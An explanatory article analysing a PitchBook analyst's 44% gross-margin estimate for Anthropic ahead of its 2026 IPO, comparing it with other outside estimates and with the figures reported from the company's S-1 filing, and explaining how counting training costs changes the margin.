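# PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's gross margin and the company's long-term commitments

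## What did the PitchBook analyst say about Anthropic's margin?

Harrison Rolfes, who covers large private companies for PitchBook, estimated in early September 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after a company pays the direct costs of what it sells. He said it had to rise to roughly 70% for Anthropic to survive the payments it had promised to make in later years. Rolfes made both remarks to Tom Lauricella of Morningstar, the investment research group that owns PitchBook, which sells data and research on private capital markets. At the time, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and sells access to them, was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time.

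When Rolfes gave the interview, Anthropic knew its actual margin, but the public had no audited accounts to check his estimate against. Anthropic (2026) had announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares. The regulator reads a confidential draft without investors seeing it. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came out on October 26, several weeks after the interview.

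The analyst's employer also has a business tie to Anthropic. PitchBook (2025) had announced the previous October that its subscribers could search its data from inside Claude, following a similar integration with Morningstar. The tie is relevant to judging his estimate, although 44% was not a flattering figure.

### The two numbers

In *How Anthropic makes money*, the first part of a conversation that Morningstar published in two parts, Lauricella asked about Anthropic's gross margins. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, said he had written a note on the subject and "estimated them to have about a 44% gross margin". He thought the number was realistic but too low to compete with software-as-a-service companies, which rent out software by subscription. He then said that Anthropic's commitments "extend out to 2030-32" and that "you need to bump that gross margin up to like 70%."

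"Like 70%" is loose, spoken wording, and Rolfes didn't give a calculation for it in the interview or list the contracts he had in mind. Right afterwards, Lauricella remarked that Microsoft and ServiceNow both have gross margins of around 70%. Because Lauricella raised those companies, their mention isn't evidence that Rolfes based his figure on established software companies. Rolfes did not take up the comparison. He replied that AI developers have to spend enormous sums on computing, staff and failed training runs to keep improving their models.

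In the second part, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes repeated both numbers but tied them to the company's valuation. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest private funding round, and it was reportedly aiming for $2 trillion at its initial public offering (IPO). To justify that price, he said, the margin would have to rise from 44% to 70%. Rolfes thus gave 70% as the margin Anthropic needed both to survive and to justify its IPO price. There is no particular reason for those two margins to be the same, since a company can meet all its commitments and still be worth much less than $2 trillion.

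The note he mentioned, *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), dates from June 9. In it, Rolfes inferred the 44% from what Anthropic reportedly expected to spend on computing per dollar of second-quarter revenue. He wrote that the company's gross margin "does not exist in the public record." By September the estimate was three months old, and it relied on a projection for a quarter that was still under way when he wrote the note.

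In the June note, Rolfes also treated a 44% margin as good news. He estimated that the $965 billion valuation required a huge increase in revenue by 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%, a range that included 44%. Three months later, he presented 44% as a serious shortfall. The higher valuation and the commitments might each account for some of the change, but he did not explain it to Lauricella.

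In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a July note, Rolfes (2026) estimated "about a 70% gross margin" on serving a leading model at a list price of $25 per million output tokens. This 70% is for one product sold at full price, so it measures something different from the September target, which applies to the whole company.

### What a gross margin measures

The definition is short:

Gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) ÷ revenue

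If Anthropic sells $100 worth of Claude at a 44% gross margin, delivering it costs $56 and leaves $44. At a 70% margin, delivering it costs $30 and leaves $70. The remainder has to cover all expenses outside the cost of revenue, such as sales staff, offices, interest and taxes, before Anthropic makes a profit. To get from 44% to 70%, Anthropic would have to cut the cost of that $100 sale almost in half, or charge about $187 for it with costs unchanged.

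Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver its product to customers, and it normally excludes research and development. The two are easy to separate at an ordinary software company, because the servers that run the product and the engineers who write the next version are different expenses. At an AI company, computing is the largest cost in both categories. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, belongs in cost of revenue when the requests come from paying customers. Training is the computing work that produces a new model, often months before anyone pays to use it, and companies normally book it under research and development.

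Companies have some discretion in how they classify costs. The Information reported that some AI start-ups count part of their inference spending as marketing, which raises their gross margins without changing their total losses.

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text about three or four characters long, with separate rates for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). At the time of the interview, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for its Claude Opus 5 model, which Rolfes converted to about 0.0033 cents per generated word. He added that these were prices, and that outsiders did not know how much it cost Anthropic to produce each word.

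Commitments are contracted future payments, in Anthropic's case mostly for computing capacity. They are not yet expenses, so they don't affect this quarter's gross margin. The 70% claim is therefore harder to test than the 44% claim, which describes revenue and costs over a single quarter. The 70% claim is about whether Anthropic can pay bills due years from now, which depends on its revenue by then as well as its gross margin.

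### What outsiders knew in September

*Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) draws on documents Anthropic gave prospective investors. Preliminary revenue for April through June was more than $11.5 billion. Anthropic had taken in $4.73 billion in the previous three months and only $787 million in the same quarter of 2025. The company also reported positive adjusted operating income for the second quarter.

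In May, Anthropic had told investors to expect $559 million of adjusted operating profit on $10.9 billion of revenue. Kwok explained in *Anthropic's turbo-growth is only half the AI story* that this adjusted figure counted the full cost of training new models but left out stock-based compensation, the shares that a company gives its employees as pay. Even with that expense left out, the expected operating margin was 5%. That margin doesn't show whether the gross margin was 44% or much higher, because operating profit is what remains after both inference and training costs, whether training is counted in cost of revenue or in operating expenses.

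The other headline number was run-rate revenue, which projects a full year's revenue from recent sales. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) put it above $65 billion at the end of July. According to a Reuters Breakingviews passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds monthly subscription income multiplied by 12. As The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* pointed out, second-quarter revenue annualizes to only about $46 billion, so July must have run far ahead of the months before it. Rolfes made a similar conversion for Lauricella and got about $5.4 billion a month, compared with a second-quarter average of about $3.8 billion.

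Rolfes put businesses' share of revenue at roughly 80%. Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* reported the company's statement that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year. These customers mostly pay for what they use instead of buying a fixed number of licenses. According to AlphaSense, the later filing confirmed this pattern, with usage making up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

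Usage-based revenue can grow or shrink quickly. Rolfes called it "repeatable but not necessarily contractual." Kwok gave the example of Uber, whose chief technology officer said the company had used up its full-year AI budget by April. A customer in that position can use less the following month, which is awkward for a supplier that has signed multi-year contracts for the capacity to serve it.

Outsiders had only a partial view of those contracts. SpaceX, which also runs data centers, had disclosed in its share filing that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* listed two other recent agreements, one with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity and one with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five. Gigawatts measure electrical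 power, which gives some idea of a data center's size but little indication of what Anthropic owes or when.

The revenue figure was also in some doubt. When a cloud company such as Amazon resells Claude, Anthropic counts everything the end customer spends as its own revenue, including the reseller's cut. OpenAI subtracts Microsoft's share before reporting revenue. Rolfes used that 20% share to illustrate the difference and said Anthropic had "a similar arrangement". The effect on Anthropic's total is probably smaller than that suggests. A source familiar with its finances told Axios that subtracting resellers' cuts would lower revenue by about 6% to 10% (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). Even that reduction would lower the margin, because the computing bill would stay the same.

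Rolfes said he still lacked audited earnings, gross margin, cash flow, and a breakdown of revenue from the largest customers.

### Why investors cared about the margin

SiliconANGLE's *The $100B question* (2026) described how technology investors had grown used to software, where gross margins run above 80% and serving one more customer costs almost nothing. With AI models, every answer uses chips and electricity, so costs rise with sales. The gross margin is therefore the first place to look for whether growth is making the company richer.

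Fortune (2026) calculated that if Anthropic traded at the average earnings multiple of companies in the Nasdaq 100 index, the proposed $2 trillion valuation would imply annual profits of roughly $59 billion to $79 billion. At the July revenue run rate of $65 billion, a 44% margin would leave about $29 billion and a 70% margin about $46 billion, before any expenses outside the cost of revenue. Both amounts are well below that range. To have even $59 billion left before those other expenses, Anthropic would need about $134 billion of revenue at the lower margin or about $84 billion at the higher one. Revenue would have to grow in either case, but by much less at the higher margin.

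Rolfes made the same point with scenarios in his June note. He valued the company at $180 billion to $290 billion with a gross margin below 35%, $550 billion to $875 billion with a margin between 40% and 50%, and $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion with a margin of 55% or more. He also assumed 2030 revenue of $150 billion to $200 billion in the worst scenario and $400 billion to $500 billion in the best, so these ranges overstate the effect of the margin alone. Still, he expected the gross margin in the S-1 to move his valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars.

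All of this assumes a shared definition of "margin", which may not have existed in September 2026. Digital Today, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were each presenting their profitability both with and without training costs. Rolfes, whose 44% came from a figure for computing as a whole, told Lauricella that he wanted to see how Anthropic calculated its "true cost of revenue", with the major costs separated.

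The choice of which costs to subtract from revenue makes an enormous difference to the margin. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Where Anthropic's Revenue Goes, and Why It Matters* (Hawthorne, 2026) reports that only $2.4 billion of that was revenue-generating, while the rest went to training, research and free use. This is how the October filing could lead to Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, less than two months after Rolfes had said 44%. Readers need to know which costs a figure subtracts before they can judge whether 44% is too low or 70% is the right target.

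## How was the 44% worked out, and what did other outsiders estimate?

Rolfes calculated the 44% by subtracting computing costs from revenue. In his June 9 note, he wrote that Anthropic had spent $0.71 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and projected $0.56 for the second. That leaves 29 cents and 44 cents of each dollar, which he read as gross margins of about 29% and 44%. The calculation includes no other costs, so it is simpler than it sounded in his September interview with Morningstar, where he described the estimate as "accounting for anything and everything I could piece together."

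### Where the inputs came from

On May 20, the Wall Street Journal published the underlying numbers from projections that Anthropic had shown investors during fundraising. PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* summarizes the Journal's story. Anthropic expected revenue to rise from $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $10.9 billion in the second, with $559 million of operating profit, and computing costs to fall from 71 cents to 56 cents per dollar of revenue. Quartz (2026) also credits the two computing ratios to the Journal. Rolfes cited CNBC's *Anthropic set to hit $10.9 billion in revenue during second quarter*, whose reporter had confirmed the revenue figures with an unnamed source. For the second quarter, the source could confirm only Anthropic's forecast, because almost six weeks of the quarter remained.

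The ratios imply a computing bill of about $3.4 billion in the first quarter and $6.1 billion in the second. Subtracting the second-quarter bill and the $559 million profit from $10.9 billion in revenue leaves about $4.2 billion for everything else, such as salaries, sales and offices. Revenue would grow by $6.1 billion between the two quarters and computing costs by only $2.7 billion. The average computing cost per dollar of revenue would fall quickly because each additional dollar of revenue would add less than 45 cents in computing costs.

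The technology critic Ed Zitron, in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, pointed to a caveat near the end of the Journal's story that it was unclear how Anthropic had booked its revenue and costs, since a private company doesn't have to follow the reporting rules for public ones. Even so, Rolfes was using the best numbers available to outsiders, and the problem is mostly with what he thought they measured.

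### What the subtraction assumes

Rolfes subtracted the full 56 cents, so he counted all of Anthropic's computing as cost of revenue, including training, research and free use. His 44% is therefore the share of revenue left after all computing costs, which is lower than a gross margin in the usual sense.

There is good evidence that the Journal's ratio covered training. Rolfes noted that the operating profit in the same set of figures was what remained after training costs. The later filing provides a better check. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure expense from that filing. Its figures work out to about 72 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter, compared with the Journal's 71 cents.

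How much this matters depends on how the computing was divided:

Gross margin = 1 − (0.56 × share of computing that serves paying customers)

The margin is 44% if the share is 100%, 58% if it is 75%, and 72% if it is 50%. It reaches 70% once the share falls to about 54%. So Anthropic might already have had the 70% gross margin that Rolfes called for in September, and he could not have ruled that out from his June inputs. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 later showed a share of about 27%, which gives a margin of 85% in this formula.

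Rolfes did not discuss this split in the note, but he wrote that the cost-of-revenue line in the S-1 would be the first hard data on what inference costs a leading AI developer. His description implies a line that includes inference but not training, which is narrower than the cost he had just subtracted. Applying that definition to his own estimate would have required him to guess the share spent on inference, giving a wide range instead of a single number.

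He also used a projection instead of the actual result, which lowered the estimate too, but by much less. Second-quarter revenue came in above $11.5 billion. If Anthropic had spent exactly the $6.1 billion on computing that its projection implied, it would have spent 53 cents per dollar of revenue, leaving a margin of 47% after all computing costs. The actual margin was about 52%, based on Sacra's report that second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times computing expense. Rolfes quoted the $11.5 billion to Lauricella in September but still gave the margin as 44%.

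But he also left out every cost of delivering Claude apart from computing, which raised his estimate of the margin. Companies usually include customer support, payment processing and the staff who keep the service running in cost of revenue. An early report in The Information, from when investors valued Anthropic at a little over $15 billion, put the gross margin at 50% to 55% after customer support and servers. Outsiders could not tell how large the omitted costs were in 2026, but they had to fit inside the $4.2 billion that also paid for Anthropic's researchers, salespeople and offices. Even $1 billion of them would have lowered the margin by only about nine points, compared with roughly 40 from counting training as a cost of revenue.

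### The discount from SpaceX

Rolfes was more cautious about the improvement from 29% to 44% than about the 44% itself. He called the 15-cent drop in computing cost the most important trend in the figures but warned that part of it might be temporary. Anthropic had just begun renting SpaceX's Colossus data centers, and the full monthly fee of $1.25 billion would apply only from July. According to Quartz, SpaceX's share filing described the payments as discounted during the two months when the capacity was coming online. Both months fell in the quarter when Anthropic expected its first operating profit.

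Zitron thought the discount explained everything. He believed that Anthropic's costs rise in line with its revenue, and that at the full rate its economics would have been the same as before. He also suspected that Anthropic had leaked the projection to take advantage of a quarter with unusually low costs.

Neither he nor Rolfes knew the size of the discount, but we can work out how large it would have to be to explain the whole improvement. An improvement of 15 cents per dollar on $10.9 billion of revenue is worth about $1.6 billion. Two months at the full rate would have cost $2.5 billion, so SpaceX would have had to take about 65% off the price in both months. That isn't impossible for a data center that is still starting up, but Anthropic would then presumably have been getting less capacity too, and the lower bill wouldn't be misleading. Zitron doubted that there was much of a ramp-up,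 because Anthropic loosened its customers' usage limits as soon as it announced the deal.

His narrower claim, that the quarter's profit depended on the discount, is easier to believe. A discount of about 22% would have been worth $559 million, as much as the entire projected operating profit.

Rolfes took a middle position, arguing that even if the discount accounted for half of the improvement, the other half came from busier chips and more efficient inference and would last whatever the price. On that assumption, the lasting margin after all compute costs would have been about 36%. He gave no source for the one-half split, which seems to be an illustration.

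Zitron also speculated that Anthropic might have cut back on training to free up chips for customers. Whether or not he is right, the 44% has a weakness as a way to track the business, because a company can raise its margin after all compute costs by training less, even if it earns no more from each customer than before.

### Other caveats, and the third-quarter test

Rolfes noted that Anthropic's revenue included the cloud resellers' cut, but he did not adjust the 44% for it. If that cut was 6% to 10% of revenue, as Axios's source said, subtracting it from revenue while keeping computing costs the same would lower the margin to about 38% to 40%.

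He also warned that stock-based pay, which the projected $559 million profit left out, could run from $500 million to $1.5 billion a quarter. Almost any amount in that range would turn the profit into a loss. This has little effect on the 44%, since Rolfes did not use operating profit to calculate it.

According to the note, the improvement was structural if computing costs per dollar of revenue kept falling in the third quarter, when SpaceX would charge the full price, and due to timing if they rose. A further fall would be hard to achieve, because three months at the full rate cost $3.75 billion, more than Anthropic's entire computing bill for the first quarter. Computing costs did rise relative to revenue. Sacra reports that revenue was 2.08 times computing expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third, a decline that Anthropic blamed mainly on expensive short-term capacity.

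A failed test of this kind is hard to interpret because the ratio would rise if customers became more expensive to serve, but also if Anthropic decided to train a larger model. Investors would want to react very differently to those two events, and Rolfes's measure cannot distinguish between them.

### How other estimates compare

Several other estimates appeared before the filing, and the ones closest to the company came from The Information, which had obtained figures that Anthropic gave investors. In November 2025, Muppidi's *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow* reported the company's most optimistic forecasts through 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* gives the accompanying margins as 50% for 2025 and 77% for 2028. These subtract server costs for paying users only. Including free users lowered them to 47% and 75%. The difference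 was larger in 2024, when the margin was negative 94% for paying users and negative 109% for all users.

The Information reported in February 2026 that Anthropic expected a gross margin of about 40% for 2025, ten points below its goal. Zitron cites an earlier report from the same outlet that inference had cost 23% more than planned, which is enough to explain the miss. If Anthropic had planned to spend 50 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers, a 23% overrun would bring that to about 61 cents and leave a margin of 39%. The close fit suggests that the 40% margin accounts for inference costs but not training costs, because the same overrun would have caused a smaller miss if training had made up part of the 50 cents.

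This 40% for 2025 isn't comparable with Rolfes's 44% for the second quarter of 2026, because the 44% is what remained after training costs as well. The small gap between them therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's margin barely moved.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, described a much larger change. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) wrote on May 1 that Anthropic's gross margin on its inference infrastructure had risen from 38% to over 70% since the start of the year. The 38% is close to The Information's figure for 2025. They credited the rise mostly to better software and newer chips, which made tokens cheaper to produce. They thought margins on the Opus models had risen even after Anthropic cut the models' price by two-thirds in November 2025.

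By July the firm's estimates were higher still. Fireside Alpha (2026), a newsletter, summarized a discussion in which SemiAnalysis's team put the gross margin at 85% or more on sales through Anthropic's API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to Claude, billed by the token. The most generous subscription plans might lose money on heavy users. A post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, calculated token costs from the price and performance of hardware and got API margins of 83% to 89%. That calculation depends on guesses about the size of Anthropic's models, which the company keeps secret, but it is useful because it reaches a similar answer by a different method.

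Bajarin and Weinbach (2026) were less optimistic in *Anthropic and the Intelligence Utility Thesis*, written in March for the research firm Creative Strategies. They used public chip prices, chipmakers' plans and the structure of business contracts to estimate a current gross margin of about 50% and forecast 58% for 2028. They knew their forecast was low, and reported a rough consensus in the 70s for the same year.

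| Estimate | Published | Period or product | Margin | Costs subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, from The Information | Late 2025 | 2028 forecast | 77% | Servers for paying users |
| The Information | February 2026 | 2025 | About 40% | Apparently servers for paying users |
| Bajarin and Weinbach | March 2026 | 2028 forecast | 58% | Inference |
| Nishball and colleagues | May 2026 | Spring 2026 | Over 70% | Inference |
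| Rolfes | June 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | 44% | All computing |
| Rolfes | July 2026 | One model at list price | About 70% | Inference |
| Fireside Alpha, on SemiAnalysis | July 2026 | API sales | 85% or more | Inference |

SemiAnalysis's "over 70%" and Rolfes's 44% describe nearly the same months and can both be correct. A 70% margin on inference means that serving customers cost 30 cents per dollar of revenue. If all computing cost 56 cents, the other 26 cents went to training, research and free use. Those 26 cents can explain the whole gap between the two estimates, without any disagreement about how efficiently Anthropic ran its models. The 85% is higher still, partly because it leaves out subscriptions.

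Bajarin and Weinbach, by contrast, had a real disagreement with SemiAnalysis about how fast serving costs would fall. Both were estimating the cost of inference, but Bajarin and Weinbach expected a lower margin in 2028 than SemiAnalysis thought Anthropic had already reached two months after their forecast. Anthropic's accounts supported SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis had commercial reasons to advertise its accuracy, since it sells its financial model of AI companies to investors. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, were already telling readers that a Journal article had confirmed their work. Still, SemiAnalysis built up costs and revenue product by product, so it could separate inference from training, which is impossible with a single ratio for the whole company.

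Rolfes and SemiAnalysis also disagreed about which customers were more profitable. In June, Rolfes suggested that margins might be only 15% to 25% on high-volume API customers and more than 60% on light subscribers. SemiAnalysis considered the API the most profitable part of the business. The filing makes Rolfes's range very hard to defend for API customers in general. If usage-based sales, which were 79% of revenue, had earned a 25% margin, the company's overall margin could not have exceeded 41%, even if subscriptions had cost nothing to serve.

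The definition of gross margin matters just as much for the 70% target. Months before Rolfes told Lauricella that Anthropic needed to reach 70%, the company's 2025 forecasts had its margin passing that level by 2028, counting only the cost of serving paying customers. To reach 70% after all computing costs, including training, Anthropic would have to cut those costs from a projected 56 cents per dollar of revenue to 30 cents.

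## What gross margin did Anthropic's own accounts show?

The accounts that Anthropic published on October 26 imply a gross margin of about 85% for the first half of 2026, nearly twice what Rolfes had estimated. Revenue for the six months came to $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The cost of revenue was $2.4 billion, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes as the cost of the tokens Anthropic serves to customers. The sum is short:

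Gross margin = (16.286 − 2.4) ÷ 16.286 = 85.3%

The $2.4 billion is a rounded number, but rounding can move the result by only about a third of a point.

The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives a gross margin of about 12%. Kahn reports that the cost of revenue rose 135% over the year, so it must have been about $1.02 billion in the earlier period, when revenue was $1.16 billion. Anthropic was then spending 88 cents to serve each dollar of revenue. A year later it was spending 15 cents, because revenue had grown 14-fold, much faster than the cost.

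Other figures suggest that the jump reflects a steep rise in the margin and not a change in what Anthropic counts, though they don't prove that the definition stayed the same. Before the filing, The Information reported a leaked gross margin of about 40% for the whole of 2025. With the first half at 12%, the second half would have been about 49%, which puts the margin at 12%, 49% and 85% in successive half-years. SemiAnalysis's estimates for inference start lower but climb just as steeply, from 38% at the start of 2026 to over 70% by May.

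Rolfes had said he was waiting for audited results, but the interim statements for January through September 2026 in the amended filing are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is normal for interim accounts, and a company is still legally liable for false statements in a registration statement.

### Where the rest of the money went

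Press reports divided Anthropic's $17.0 billion of first-half operating expenses in two ways. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, lists them by what Anthropic bought: $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion on personnel, and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships. That leaves about $1.7 billion for everything else. Kahn sorts the expenses by purpose and gives two categories, $2.4 billion for cost of revenue and $9.7 billion for research and development.

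The $2.4 billion cannot be one more item on Franzen's list, because only $1.7 billion of the total remains unexplained. It has to overlap with the items already there. Hawthorne's account of the filing fits this, since she treats the $2.4 billion as the part of the computing bill that generated revenue. On that reading, the first half looks like this:

| Expense, first half of 2026 | Billions of dollars | Per $100 of revenue |
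|---|---|---|
| Computing for paying customers | 2.4 | $15 |
| All other computing | 6.5 | $40 |
| Personnel | 3.2 | $19 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.2 | $19 |
| Everything else | 1.7 | $11 |
| Total | 17.0 | $104 |

The gross margin subtracts only the first row and leaves $85. Rolfes's measure subtracts the first two rows and leaves $45. The $40 difference is the second row, which paid for training, research and free use. If Anthropic's cost of revenue also includes some support staff or payment fees, a little of the first row belongs further down the table, but the gross margin is still 85%.

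Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for developing future models. That can't be right, because Anthropic's entire computing bill was $8.945 billion, and $2.4 billion of it went to serving paying customers, leaving at most $6.5 billion for research. The likeliest explanation is that $9.7 billion is the total research and development expense, including researchers' pay, which would explain how it exceeds the computing bill. The remaining $6.5 billion of computing and the $3.15 billion of personnel costs add up to $9.7 billion. Some of that wasn't spent on research, since Anthropic also employs salespeople and lawyers and spends some computing on free users, so other research costs probably make up the difference.

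Someone checking Rolfes who made this error would subtract both $2.4 billion and $9.7 billion from revenue as computing costs and get a margin of 26%, but the actual margin for the half-year was 45%.

### Rebuilding the 44% from actual results

Anthropic publishes a metric that makes this check easy. It calls the metric compute efficiency, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, explains it as revenue compared with the cost of the data center capacity that runs its models. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, confirms that the cost side includes training new models as well as serving customers. It therefore covers the same costs as Rolfes's 44%, and one converts directly into the other:

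Margin after all compute = 1 − (1 ÷ compute efficiency)

At an efficiency of 1, computing costs equal revenue and the margin is zero. At 2, the margin is 50%, and raising the efficiency to 3 adds only about 17 points more. A 70% margin on this measure requires an efficiency of 3.33, and the highest Anthropic has reported for a quarter is 2.08.

The quarterly amounts come from subtraction. Sacra gives computing expense of $18.808 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $9.863 billion for the third quarter, which leaves $8.945 billion for the first half. Dividing second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion by 2.08 gives computing expense of about $5.56 billion for that quarter, which leaves about $3.39 billion for the first. Similar subtractions give the figures for 2025.

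| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | All computing ($ billion) | Compute efficiency | Margin after all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 0.50 | −100% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.67 | −48% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 | 28% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 | 52% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 | 42% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 33.24 | 18.81 | 1.77 | 43% |

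*Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported the same third-quarter result in terms of cost, with computing taking 58% of revenue.

Rolfes's gross margin estimate of 29% for the first quarter was almost exactly right, but his 44% for the second quarter was eight points too low. Higher revenue than forecast explains about three of those points. The other five came from the computing bill, which was roughly $550 million smaller than Anthropic had told investors to expect.

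The forecast of operating profit was even further off. Anthropic had projected $559 million for the second quarter, before stock-based pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted operating profit of about $2.2 billion for that quarter, a margin of 19%, excluding stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Including those costs, the operating profit was $974 million. The difference of about $1.2 billion is within the range Rolfes had suggested for stock-based pay alone, and is more than the entire profit Anthropic had forecast.

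The 44% estimate is closest to the nine-month margin of 43%, but only by luck, because Rolfes was not trying to estimate an average across quarters with margins of 28%, 52% and 42%. The quarterly margin also moved much more than he expected, rising by 24 points and then falling by 10. Each additional dollar of revenue came with about 32 cents of additional computing costs between the first and second quarters, and about 80 cents between the second and third.

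The 44% figure was about 40 points too low as an estimate of gross margin for the first half. INDmoney, an investing platform that published the same ratios before the filing, more accurately described the remaining 44 cents as the amount left after compute cost.

PitchBook doesn't appear to have revised the estimate since the filing. A revision would matter for the valuation scenarios in Rolfes's June note, because a 45% margin fits the middle scenario and an 85% margin fits the best one. Rolfes built the scenarios around the lower margin, but anyone using them would first have to decide which of the two they refer to.

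### The third-quarter gross margin

The 85% figure covers results only through June. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added results through September, but Nolan's report on it gives total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter without a separate cost of revenue. The total computing bill still narrows the range of possible gross margins for that quarter.

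If paying customers had used the same 27% of computing as in the first half, the cost of revenue would have been about $2.6 billion and the gross margin about 84%. If they had instead used all $5.0 billion of the computing that Anthropic rented at short notice, plus 27% of the remaining $4.9 billion, the cost of revenue would have been $6.3 billion and the margin about 63%. This second case is deliberately harsh. The gross margin would have fallen below 70% only if paying customers had used more than half of all computing, about twice their share in the first half.

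A fall in the gross margin is quite plausible, then, but a fall of 15 points or more would need a big shift in how Anthropic used its chips. Without the third quarter's cost of revenue, it would be a mistake to quote 85% as that quarter's margin too.

### Free users and cloud partners

Judging by Hawthorne's breakdown, Anthropic leaves the cost of answering free users out of the $2.4 billion. A reasonable argument for this is that free use is partly a way to find paying customers, and companies don't normally include advertising in cost of revenue. The argument against it is that free answers use the same chips as paid ones, and a company that needs a free product to attract subscribers can't simply stop paying for it.

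Counting the cost of free users probably makes little difference to Anthropic's gross margin. In the company forecasts that leaked in 2025, including them lowered the margin by only two or three percentage points for 2025 and 2028. To bring the first-half figure down from 85% to 70%, free use would have had to cost about $2.5 billion, slightly more than Anthropic spent on paying users. That would be surprising, since Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

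Marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of first-half revenue, according to Lorica, or about $7.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, found that Anthropic still books these sales gross in the filing, so its revenue includes the partners' fees.

Under US accounting rules, the treatment depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it. A company that controls it is the principal and records the full price, while one that arranges the sale for someone else is an agent and records only its share. Futurum Group had predicted in June that the regulator would examine this classification closely.

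Even after a company has decided to record the full price, it has to put the partner's fee somewhere. Take a $100 sale through a cloud marketplace, and assume that the partner keeps $20 and that serving the customer costs $15, the company-wide average:

| Accounting treatment | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross margin | Left after serving cost and fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price as revenue, fee under sales and marketing | $100 | $15 | 85% | $65 |
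| Full price as revenue, fee in cost of revenue | $100 | $35 | 65% | $65 |
| Only Anthropic's share as revenue | $80 | $15 | 81% | $65 |

Anthropic ends up with the same $65 each time, yet its gross margin on the sale could be anything from 65% to 85%.

The sizes of the expenses suggest that Anthropic uses the first treatment. Axios's source put the resellers' cuts at 6% to 10% of total revenue, or $1.0 billion to $1.6 billion for the half-year. If the $2.4 billion cost of revenue included those fees, Anthropic would have spent only $0.8 billion to $1.4 billion serving all its paying customers, and Hawthorne's description of the full $2.4 billion as computing would be wrong. The $3.17 billion that Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships is large enough to include the fees, which could count as partnership spending. The source's range implies a fee of roughly 12% to 21% on marketplace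 sales, so the $20 in the example is toward the high end.

The effect on the company's overall margin is smaller than on a single marketplace sale, because more than half of revenue involves no marketplace. If marketplaces took a 20% fee on every sale, moving those fees into cost of revenue would lower the first-half gross margin from 85% to about 76%. Recording only Anthropic's share of each sale as revenue would lower it to about 84%, so the margin would stay above 70% under either method.

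### Should training count?

Training and research probably account for most of the $40 per $100 that separates the two margins. Standard accounting leaves them out of cost of revenue, with good reason, because Anthropic doesn't have to train another model to answer another request. To decide whether a customer is worth having at a given price, it should look at the cost of serving that customer, not the money already spent on training. Drug companies also leave laboratory work out of cost of revenue.

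Another problem with subtracting training costs as they are incurred is that it counts the cost of future models against sales of current ones. Much of the computing that Anthropic paid for in the first half of 2026 went into models that had not yet brought in any revenue.

But Claude models don't sell for nearly as long as a patented drug can. Lorica reports that models released during the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. If customers move on that quickly, training seems closer to a recurring expense than a long-term investment. He also doubts that Anthropic could stop, arguing that cutting research might raise its margins for a while but could give competitors an opening.

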